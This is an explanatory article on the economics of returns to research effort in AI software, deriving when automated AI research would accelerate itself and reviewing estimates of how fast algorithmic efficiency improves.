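# Returns to research effort in AI software and whether automated research accelerates itself

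## What returns to research effort means

In the economics of growth, returns to research effort measure how fast a technology improves relative to how fast the research behind it expands. Economists have estimated these returns for whole economies and for particular technologies, such as computer chips and crops. More recently, they have studied AI software, meaning the training methods, model designs and code that determine how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power.

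Returns to research effort in AI software are how much the software improves when the research that goes into it doubles. They matter especially because AI systems have begun to do some of that research, so better software can mean more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. Whether progress then speeds up or fades depends largely on one ratio, the returns parameter r. In the simplest case, it speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

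### Efficiency, effort and elasticity

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the compute, A has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete measure, the time it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It reports that this time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold, or about nine and a half doublings. Developers mostly use the compute they save to train more capable models, so the definition holds performance fixed and counts only the compute needed to reach it.

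Research effort, written R, is the combined amount of people, AI systems that do research, and compute for experiments in use at a given time. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly assume that these inputs can be combined into one number, and they state that this requires every kind of input to interact with the existing stock of knowledge in the same way. The assumption lets them use the historical record of human research to predict what will happen when AI systems supply the effort.

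An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. If Y = X^a, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is the exponent a. Doubling X then multiplies Y by 2^a, so Y doubles if the elasticity is 1 and rises by about 41 per cent if it is 0.5.

### The Jones law of motion

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model that answered to an awkward fact. Growth in the United States has averaged about two per cent a year over two centuries, although the country has come to spend far more on research. An influential model by Paul Romer, from 1990, implied that a larger research effort should have made the economy grow faster. Jones's equation allows research to grow without any such acceleration:

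(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, its proportional improvement per year. On the right, θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. The two exponents determine the returns to research effort.

The duplication exponent λ (lambda) measures how the rate of discovery at a given moment depends on the number of researchers. Two people searching a house for a lost key do better than one, but they look in some of the same drawers, and a tenth searcher adds very little. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ = 0.5. A value above 1 would mean that researchers help each other enough for doubling their number to more than double the rate.

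The difficulty exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further improvement gets as a technology matures. For example, someone who wants to halve a heating bill can start with draught strips and loft insulation. Halving it again takes new windows, and halving it a third time may take new walls. Each step gives the same proportional gain but takes more work than the one before. In the equation, every doubling of A divides the growth rate from a fixed research effort by 2^β, so the rate halves if β is 1 and falls to a quarter if β is 2.

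Different values of β give quite different worlds. With β = 0 and λ = 1 the equation turns into Romer's model, in which a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth for ever. A negative β would mean that past discoveries make the next proportional gain easier, so that even a constant team speeds up. The case between 0 and 1 is easy to misread. Multiply both sides by A and the equation becomes

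dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

For β between 0 and 1, the absolute gain per year still grows as A grows, so past work helps present work. But the gain grows more slowly than A itself, so the percentage growth rate falls. The absolute gains shrink only when β is above 1. "Ideas are getting harder to find", the usual slogan for a positive β, therefore also covers fields where researchers achieve more each year in absolute terms. Jones wrote the equation for total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) recount in *Estimating Idea Production* that others have since applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medical innovation.

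What happens if a field holds its research effort constant? Call the initial growth rate g₀. The equation then gives a growth rate after t years of

g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

Suppose β = 1 and a field's efficiency is growing at a rate that would triple it in a year, which is a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1. If research effort then stays constant, efficiency rises 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Efficiency keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Keeping the growth rate steady requires effort to keep growing.

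Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. It is endogenous because deliberate research produces it inside the model. It is only "semi" because its long-run pace depends on how fast research effort expands, which in Jones's model depends ultimately on population growth, a factor outside the model. If a government doubles its research budget once, growth speeds up for a while and then drifts back to its old rate, but the level of technology stays permanently higher. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) keeps this framework and links several research sectors in a network, so that progress in one raises the productivity of research in the others. Automation matters in such a model because the technology can then supply some of the extra research effort that would otherwise have to come from outside.

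### From the two exponents to one ratio

The two exponents combine into a single number. Write g_A for the growth rate of efficiency and g_R for the growth rate of research effort, take logarithms of Jones's equation, and see how each side changes over time:

rate of change of ln(g_A) = λ × g_R − β × g_A

Growing effort pushes the growth rate up, and growing difficulty drags it down. On a balanced growth path, where efficiency and effort both grow at constant rates, the left-hand side is zero and the two forces cancel. Then λ × g_R = β × g_A, and so

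r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

The system tends toward the balanced path. Growth slows when efficiency is growing faster than the path allows, because the drag then outweighs the push, and it picks up when efficiency is growing more slowly. The ratio r is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles. If a field keeps its effort at twice the level it would otherwise have had, its efficiency ends up 2^r times as high as it would have been.

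Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year, so g_A = ln 3. On the rough data available, they take research effort to triple each year as well, so g_R = ln 3 and r = g_A / g_R = 1. If effort had grown ninefold a year, r would have been ln 3 / ln 9, or one half. The logarithms are necessary because growth compounds. A ninefold rise is two triplings, so two triplings of effort would have produced one tripling of efficiency.

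The formula is useful because it needs only two growth rates, and measuring λ and β separately is much harder. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly compares the speed of software progress with the growth of the research effort behind it. But fields with the same r can differ in ways the ratio doesn't show. A field with λ = β = 1 and a field with λ = β = 0.5 both have r = 1, yet the second has much more duplicated work and takes longer to settle down after a change in effort.

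The formula also depends on steady growth. When research effort surges and discoveries have yet to catch up, g_A is still rising, and the measured ratio understates the true r. When g_A is falling, the ratio overstates it. Cunningham and colleagues consider steady growth a reasonable benchmark for the past because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth. They do not expect it to hold if AI begins to accelerate AI research, so the method is least reliable in the situation people most want it to predict.

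### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known measurements of β outside software come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which treats long-run growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their research productivity. The paper calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so that higher wages are not counted as more research. Research productivity is then the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. In Jones's notation, with λ set to 1, it equals θ × A^(−β), so β is the percentage fall in research productivity for each one per cent rise in A. Estimating β this way does not require a balanced growth path.

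Bloom and colleagues found that research effort was rising substantially across industries, products and firms while research productivity was falling sharply. Their most quoted example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The figure implies a high r, although people often cite it as evidence of exhaustion. Chip density doubled about 20 times over the four decades, while an 18-fold rise in researchers is a little over four doublings of effort. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of nearly 5 and a β of about 0.2. Ideas about chips did get harder to find, in the sense that β is above zero, but each doubling of research effort still produced almost five doublings of density.

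Crop yields improve far more slowly than chips do, so a large rise in research produces few doublings of yield. An OECD book summarises the finding that yields of a variety of crops have kept growing only because agricultural research expanded substantially. As an illustration, if a crop's yield doubles over forty years while research on it grows sixfold, r is about 0.4.

Returns are even lower for the US economy as a whole than for chips. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1 for total factor productivity. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, puts the corresponding r at about 0.32. Epoch AI's own estimation method gave a median of about 0.25. At an r of 0.32, doubling the economy's productivity takes between eight and nine times the research effort. Some later work uses a revised β of 2.4,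 which, with λ still at 1, raises r to about 0.42 and reduces the required increase to roughly fivefold.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the consequences of automated research, puts the growth of global research effort at less than 5 per cent a year. By the balanced-path formula, effort growing that fast can sustain productivity growth of at most 1.6 per cent a year in the long run if r is 0.32, and at most 2.1 per cent if r is 0.42.

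Much of the gap between 5 and 0.32 comes from the units used to measure progress, so it doesn't show that chip researchers are fifteen times better at their jobs. If someone replaced A with its square, every doubling would count as two, and r would double for the same research. A chip with twice the transistor density is not twice as valuable, so a measure of progress closer to economic value would give a lower r. A measure can also miss some kinds of progress. The OECD book reports that Kressel disputes the use of transistor density because much of the research effort goes into energy efficiency and other improvements. Counting that effort but not the improvements it produced makes returns look lower than they are.

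Measuring A in units of compute makes sense for AI software because it tracks how many AI researchers the same chips can run. If software improvements halve the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so doubling A doubles research labour. But as Epoch AI points out, some of the available data on software progress measure how efficiently systems train, or how many examples they need to learn, rather than how much compute a finished system needs to run. An r estimated from training efficiency therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to the number of AI researchers a data centre can run.

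### Current effort and cumulative effort

Writers on AI use r in two ways, and published figures are not always comparable. Epoch AI and Cunningham and colleagues relate efficiency to current effort, the research going on at a given time, and for them r is λ/β. Others count how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles, meaning all the research that anyone has put into the field so far. To see when the two agree, solve Jones's equation for A. For positive β, and once the starting level has become negligible,

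A^β = β × θ × (the sum over time of R^λ)

If λ = 1, the sum on the right is cumulative effort, and A rises as cumulative effort to the power 1/β, so both conventions give r = 1/β. They also agree for any λ if effort has been growing exponentially for some time, because cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as current effort, and dividing g_A by either rate gives λ/β.

The two conventions give different values of r when λ differs from 1 and effort stops growing exponentially. Suppose that a field has λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5 and holds its number of researchers constant. Its r is 1 when measured against current effort. But efficiency rises with the square of the time elapsed, while cumulative effort rises in proportion to time, so each doubling of cumulative effort brings two doublings of efficiency, and r measured against cumulative effort is 2. The cumulative figure is higher because cumulative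 effort grows here through more years of research, which avoids the duplication that comes from crowding more people into the same year.

Current and cumulative effort also respond to hiring at different speeds. If a field's effort has tripled every year, its cumulative effort equals about eleven months of work at the current rate. If the field then doubles its staff overnight, current effort doubles immediately, but cumulative effort takes about five and a half months to double.

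## The condition under which automated research accelerates itself

Jones's equation treats research effort as set outside the model. Once AI systems do the research, more efficient software enlarges the workforce, so research effort also depends on software efficiency. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the larger workforce may not find the next one sooner.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine than itself. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues object that he left out diminishing returns. His premise shows that machine design could continue without people, but not that each new design would arrive sooner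 than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the gap with a toy example in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double computational efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18. Progress slows even though AI does all the work. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and together they never take more than eight months. If each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes two months.

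Full automation and acceleration are therefore different. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between AI systems being able to do the research as well and as cheaply as people and a firm handing the research over to them. Regulation or slow adoption might keep people employed in research long after AI systems could replace them.

### Deriving the threshold

The toy example has an exact counterpart in Jones's equation:

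(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

With full automation and fixed hardware, the amount of AI research labour is proportional to the efficiency of the software. Write R = c × A, where the constant c depends on how many chips the developer gives to research. Substituting for R gives

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Efficiency now appears on the right only once, with the exponent λ − β. Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as A rises. If the two are equal, r is 1 and the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls.

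The balanced-path formula gives the same threshold. Steady growth requires g_A = r × g_R, and full automation makes research effort grow as fast as efficiency, so g_R = g_A. Both equations can hold only if r = 1. If r is greater than 1, research effort grows faster than steady progress requires, and progress speeds up.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the same substitution and credits it to much earlier work by the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec. His notation can mislead because he uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt, rather than for λ/β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but other values can differ. A field with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 has an r of 1.2 under the λ/β definition and 1.1 under Ord's.

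The derivation treats AI labour as the only input to research, although experiments also need computing power. It also assumes that λ and β measured on human researchers apply to AI systems.

### How quickly progress speeds up

Suppose that AI systems take over all the research when efficiency is tripling every year, or doubling about every 7.6 months. The table shows the factor by which efficiency grows in each following year, with λ at 0.6 and three values of β.

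| Year after full automation | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | r = 1 (β = 0.6) | r = 0.8 (β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| All five years | about 2,900 | 243 | 55 |

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the one before. The doubling times have a finite sum, so the formula diverges after 1 / ((λ − β) × g₀) years, where g₀ is the initial growth rate. With g₀ = ln 3, that is about 9 years. Most of the acceleration comes near the end. The growth rate takes about four and a half years to double, and by then efficiency has risen about a thousandfold.

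With r = 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.11 times as long as the one before, and the growth rate halves in about six years. Efficiency keeps rising but stays finite at every date.

An r slightly above 1 means slow acceleration, and the first-year figures of 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8 would be hard to tell apart with existing measurements. Progress can also be fast for a while even as it slows. In one Forethought scenario, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer, yet AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

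The dates depend as much on the initial growth rate as on r. Switching to AI researchers could by itself raise that rate sharply, since a developer with enough chips to train a leading model could run a very large number of copies of it. Forethought's rough guess is that efficiency would then double every one or two months. If it doubled every month at the start, the r = 1.2 case would diverge after about 14 months instead of nine years.

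The pace also depends on how much work is duplicated. In general, each doubling takes 2^(−λ × (1 − 1/r)) times as long as the last. With r still at 1.2 but λ at 1, meaning no work is duplicated, the ratio falls from 0.93 to 0.89 and the divergence comes after about 5.5 years.

More than twenty researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, apply this reasoning to published values of r in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They take central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 and conclude that, if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. The simple formula gives longer times. If progress starts at a tripling a year and no work is duplicated, the pace takes 1.7 years to rise tenfold at an r of 1.9 and 4.9 years at an r of 1.2. For it to do so in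 1.5 years, progress would have to start faster.

### Better researchers as well as cheaper ones

The threshold of 1 assumes that doubling efficiency only doubles the number of AI researchers. But a developer that finds a way to train with less compute can use the compute it saves to train a more capable model, and its AI researchers may then choose better experiments or make fewer mistakes.

Suppose research effort grows as A^k, where k is 1 if software gains only add more copies and higher if they also make each copy better. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(kλ−β), and progress accelerates if r is above 1/k. With k = 1.5, the threshold falls to about 0.67. The fading case in the table, with an r of 0.8, would then accelerate, and each doubling would take about 90% as long as the one before.

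Forethought handles the same issue by counting a gain in capability as a doubling of software if it raises the AI systems' total cognitive output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. The threshold then stays at 1, and gains in researcher quality show up as a higher r. Either method works, but using both would count those gains twice.

Ord regards models in which A stands only for efficiency as models of a "labour explosion". He considers them something of a lower bound, because AI systems could always spend some of their effort on making their successors more intelligent.

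The threshold for r can also rise. If most software gains reduced the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to run it, and extra capability did little for research, k would be below 1 and r would have to be well above 1.

### Loop strength

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that covers all these cases and doesn't require full automation. They split the path from efficiency to research effort into two steps. Higher algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability, written C, and higher capability raises research effort. Each step has an elasticity. The elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is then

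(1 − β) + λ × (response of R to C) × (response of C to A)

The 1 − β is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which was already present in Jones's model. The rest is the effect that runs through AI systems. Progress accelerates if the whole expression is above 1, because dA/dt then grows faster than A does. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives

r × (response of R to C) × (response of C to A) > 1

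The left-hand side is the loop strength. If software gains only add copies of AI researchers and those copies do all the work, the two responses multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1.

Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in capability raises research effort by 1.2 per cent. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency then raises research effort by 0.6 per cent. With an r of 1.2, the loop strength is only 0.72 (0.6 × 1.2), so progress would fade unless some outside input kept growing. Sustained acceleration would require an r above 1.67.

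This formulation has the advantage of needing only the elasticities at the current state of the technology. Cunningham and colleagues think nobody knows the full function by which people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce discoveries, partly because nobody understands how human and AI abilities differ. A firm could still observe how much its research output rises when it starts using a better model.

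The responses may change as AI improves, so an acceleration may not last. Consider a training process with two parts that each use half the compute, only one of which AI systems know how to improve. If they make that part a hundred times as efficient, total compute falls by just under half, because the other part uses as much as before, and overall efficiency slightly less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, and they think "growth spurts" are a likely result. A spurt would end when the unimproved part came to use most of the compute, unless AI systems had begun to improve that part too.

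The acceleration could also be limited to a particular set of skills, even if the condition holds. AI systems could become very good at optimising algorithms, where changes can be tested quickly, without improving nearly as much at work for which little training data exists. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while AI's usefulness to the rest of the economy did not. For broad abilities to accelerate as well, the effect of algorithmic efficiency on them must not weaken too quickly.

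### Acceleration, infinity and delay

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI capability speeding up without any growth in outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. In the equation with constant λ and β, the two coincide because any r above 1 sends capability to infinity in finite time.

Ord shows that the coincidence comes from the choice of equation. If dA/dt = A × log(A), the growth rate is log(A), which rises without limit, yet A grows as an exponential of an exponential and stays finite at every date. Ord thinks such an equation is plausible if A counts AI researchers and each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their total number, for instance because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily invalidate it. He also doubts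 that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A formula that diverges at some date must stop describing the world by then.

Ord's stronger argument is that a new idea takes time to make the next round of research more productive, because it must first pass through experiments and often through training and testing. He calls this time the generation time. Solomonoff's 1985 example shows why it matters. In the example, AI systems supply the labour that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and after four years the number of doublings is infinite.

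The example works only because the time each step takes shrinks towards zero. If every step took at least, say, a week, only finitely many steps would fit into any finite period, and finitely many finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Ord proves that, when progress comes in steps, it can become infinite in a finite time only if the durations of the steps have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite one. The improvements may shrink from one step to the next, provided they don't shrink too fast.

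Growth rates can still rise for a long time under a fixed minimum. Ord points out that a capability measure that grew 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the third and so on indefinitely would never reach infinity, though many readers would expect it to after seeing the first three months. He thinks it plausible that research would speed up as AI systems replaced people and then settle at a steady, much higher growth rate once the loop could get no shorter.

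Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold an acceleration back: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and time-intensive work. A training run can take three months or more, and they know of no direct evidence on how much that would slow an automated research programme. Developers could shorten the loop by repeatedly updating an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, but nobody knows how far that can go.

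A delay does not change the threshold, according to Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). He borrows the logic of epidemics, where an infection spreads if each case causes more than one further case. His reproduction number compares how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, after losses in testing and deployment, with how much harder the gain makes further progress. If research effort is proportional to efficiency and capability is the logarithm of efficiency, the reproduction number is λ/β, which is r.

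A small extra gain grows over successive development cycles if the reproduction number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The length of the cycle does not change this, but it limits how fast the gain can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the gain grows by at most 20 per cent per cycle, or 44 per cent a year. Adding chips or researchers cannot raise that limit, but shortening the cycle to three months could let the gain roughly double in a year.

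Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A developer that keeps adding staff and chips can progress quickly with a reproduction number below 1, and progress could look ordinary for some time after the number passes 1.

### Loops across laboratories, technologies and the economy

Research groups copy from each other, so the feedback within a single laboratory may understate the total. Suppose that at each of two laboratories, a gain in capability leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large through the laboratory's own research. If the laboratories were isolated, the gains at each would shrink over time. If a gain at one laboratory also leads to a gain 0.4 times as large at the other, equal gains at both lead to gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 times as large, and progress at both accelerates. Burtsev extends his threshold to any number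 of laboratories in this way.

Davidson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to different technologies. Each technology has an accumulated level, such as software efficiency or chip quality, which may affect how fast the others improve. Their condition uses a table of elasticities with one row and one column for each technology. Each entry is the percentage change in the row technology's rate of improvement when the column technology's level rises by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which multiplying by the table scales the one mix of growth rates whose proportions it leaves unchanged.

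An example with two technologies, software and hardware, shows how this works. In this example, software follows the fading case, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75. The elasticity of software improvement is then 1 + 0.6 − 0.75 = 0.85 with respect to software and 0.6 with respect to hardware, since more computing power runs more AI researchers. Hardware has a β of 0.2, in line with the history of chip density, and a λ of 1, and AI systems supply only 5 per cent of its research input. The elasticity of hardware improvement is then 0.05 with respect to software and 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 with respect to hardware.

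| | 1 per cent better software | 1 per cent more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on software improvement | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Effect on hardware improvement | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Neither technology could sustain an acceleration by itself, because 0.85 is below 1, but the dominant eigenvalue of the table is about 1.02. When software grows about three and a half times as fast as hardware, each contributes enough to the other for both growth rates to rise. A small amount of automation in a field with mild diminishing returns is enough to raise the eigenvalue above 1. The example assumes that better chips replace the old ones at once, but factories and data centres take years to build.

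Money provides another route. More capable AI raises output, and higher output pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition with three terms that must add up to more than 1:

- the loop strength through software;
- the response of output to capability, multiplied by the combined response of capability to training compute and data;
- the loop in which higher output pays for more computing power for experiments and for AI researchers, which speeds up software.

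If the software loop has a strength of 0.85 and the other two terms add 0.15 and 0.05, the total is 1.05. The middle term involves no algorithmic progress, so in principle it could drive growth in capability by itself. The condition assumes that investment in chips and data rises in proportion to output, which can mean the income of a whole economy or the revenue of one AI company. AI companies already spend revenue from their models on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

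Economists disagree about how much automating research could raise growth without these loops. Trammell and Korinek survey the literature and conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise growth. They also conclude that automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that enough automation of innovation could make output take off towards infinity.

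Davidson and colleagues combine the technological and economic loops in a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of other sectors produces a singularity, meaning growth that passes every finite rate, within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. Ord argues that such a singularity cannot happen while each round of research and manufacturing takes some minimum time.

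## Measuring how fast AI software improves

The balanced-path formula for r requires the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, g_A, which nobody can observe directly. At best, researchers know how much compute a training run used and how well the model performs, and they have to infer how much of the performance came from better software. One method is to choose a level of performance and track how much compute is needed to reach it each year. The other is to fit an equation that predicts performance from compute and attribute the remaining improvement to software.

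### Following one level of performance

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet was the best system for recognising objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, worked out how much compute it took to train later networks to the same accuracy. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, which they describe as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. Moore's law would have brought an 11-fold gain over the same period. The later networks needed fewer passes through the training pictures and fewer calculations per picture.

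This method needs no theory of how performance depends on compute, but the starting point affects the result. AlexNet's developers trained it for 90 passes through the images, but it had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, or a doubling about every 17 months.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, the seventh root of 700. This is a continuous growth rate, g_A, of ln(700)/7, or 0.94 a year, and a doubling about every nine months. Training time can stand in for compute if the savings come from doing fewer calculations. Gundlach finds in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that reductions in the number of calculations track training time well.

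GPT-2's performance is a very low bar in 2026. Gains measured at that level may understate those at the frontier, because software gains tend to be larger in larger training runs, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gains at higher levels are hard to measure because the best models score close to full marks on most new benchmarks within a year or two, and developers often keep their training compute secret. Anson Ho, who reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), notes that many of the resulting trend lines run through only a handful of models. Some imply absurd gains, such as 30,000-fold in a year.

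### Treating software as a residual

Economists measure growth in total factor productivity as the Solow residual, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that estimates of software progress usually work the same way, with capability in place of output and training compute in place of labour and capital. Suppose a new model used ten times as much compute as its predecessor and performs as well as the old software would have with thirty times as much. Compute explains a factor of ten, and the remaining factor of three counts as software progress.

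Nobody ran the old software with thirty times the compute, so the comparison relies on a scaling law, an equation that predicts performance from the resources used in training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used the form

prediction error = a / N^p + b / D^q

Here N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other four letters are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. The researchers assumed that better software makes each parameter and each word of text count for more, at constant yearly rates, and estimated those rates from the data. If software doubles the effective size of a model every T_N years and the effective amount of text every T_D years, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D) years.

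"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" used data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for predicting text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, two standard collections. It compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a factor of 2.7 a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which most later writers round to three. The paper found no strong evidence of a drastic, lasting speed-up, although its test could have missed a small one.

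Compute and software improved together over the period, which makes their effects hard to separate. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, but the data contain no gain as large as 10,000-fold. The equation also assumes, falsely, that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Ho has since acknowledged an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias such estimates in either direction. By that argument, the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

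*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month halving with two similar estimates, a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of about 3-fold a year derived from the falling prices of open models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the price-based estimate reflects the cost of running models, while the eight-month figure concerns the cost of training them.

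### Measuring the whole training process

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured progress only in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use post-training to teach the model, for example, to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. An estimate that covers both stages has to be based on what the finished model can do.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, in the time people need for it, that an AI system completes half the time. Their residual is

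g_A = (growth rate of the time horizon) / γ − (growth rate of training compute)

where γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. They estimated γ from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained by nearly the same methods, so differences in ability within a family come mostly from compute.

Software progress can be roughly estimated by subtracting the growth rate of training compute from that of effective compute. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, a growth rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing this by γ, which is about 0.45, gives a growth rate of about 2.62 for effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute quadrupled every year, it accounts for 1.39 of this. Software accounts for the remaining 1.23, a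 factor of about 3.4 a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5, with an interval from 1.9 to 37.

The interval is wide partly because the result is very sensitive to γ. With the same time horizons and compute, a γ of 0.35 would give a 7.4-fold improvement a year, and a γ of 0.6 only 1.8-fold. The paper advises caution because its estimate of γ comes from only two model families.

A larger set of tests does not remove the difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, by a method that also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for a model's ability. They then fitted

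capability = k × ln(training compute) + software quality

where k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys. They took k from three generations of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. Software quality at the frontier of capability rose by 0.297 points a year, and dividing that by k converts it into compute. Efficiency therefore rose by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

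The choice of model family greatly changes this result. The second Llama generation alone gives 4-fold a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold, and the whole range runs from 1 to 50. Llama 3.1 has the lowest k of the three, meaning that added compute raises its capability least. Software must then explain more of the observed improvement, and each point of improvement is also equivalent to more compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues do not know why Llama 3.1 differs. They trust it less, but they had no strong reason to exclude it.

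The estimate also depends on which models count as the frontier. Following the models with the best software at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate from six to about nine, with a range of 3 to 40. A very capable model can have mediocre software if its developer spent enough on compute.

In his 2026 review, Ho's best guess is about 10-fold a year for all of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. He presents this as his own judgement, and the estimates he collected for pretraining range from 1.1 to 300. As a check, he compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the much older GPT-3, which used about as much training compute but scores far lower on a test of general knowledge, and got only 2-fold to 5-fold a year. He also questions the tenfold rate because it would imply a million-fold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model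 DeepSeek-V3, although the two designs are not very different.

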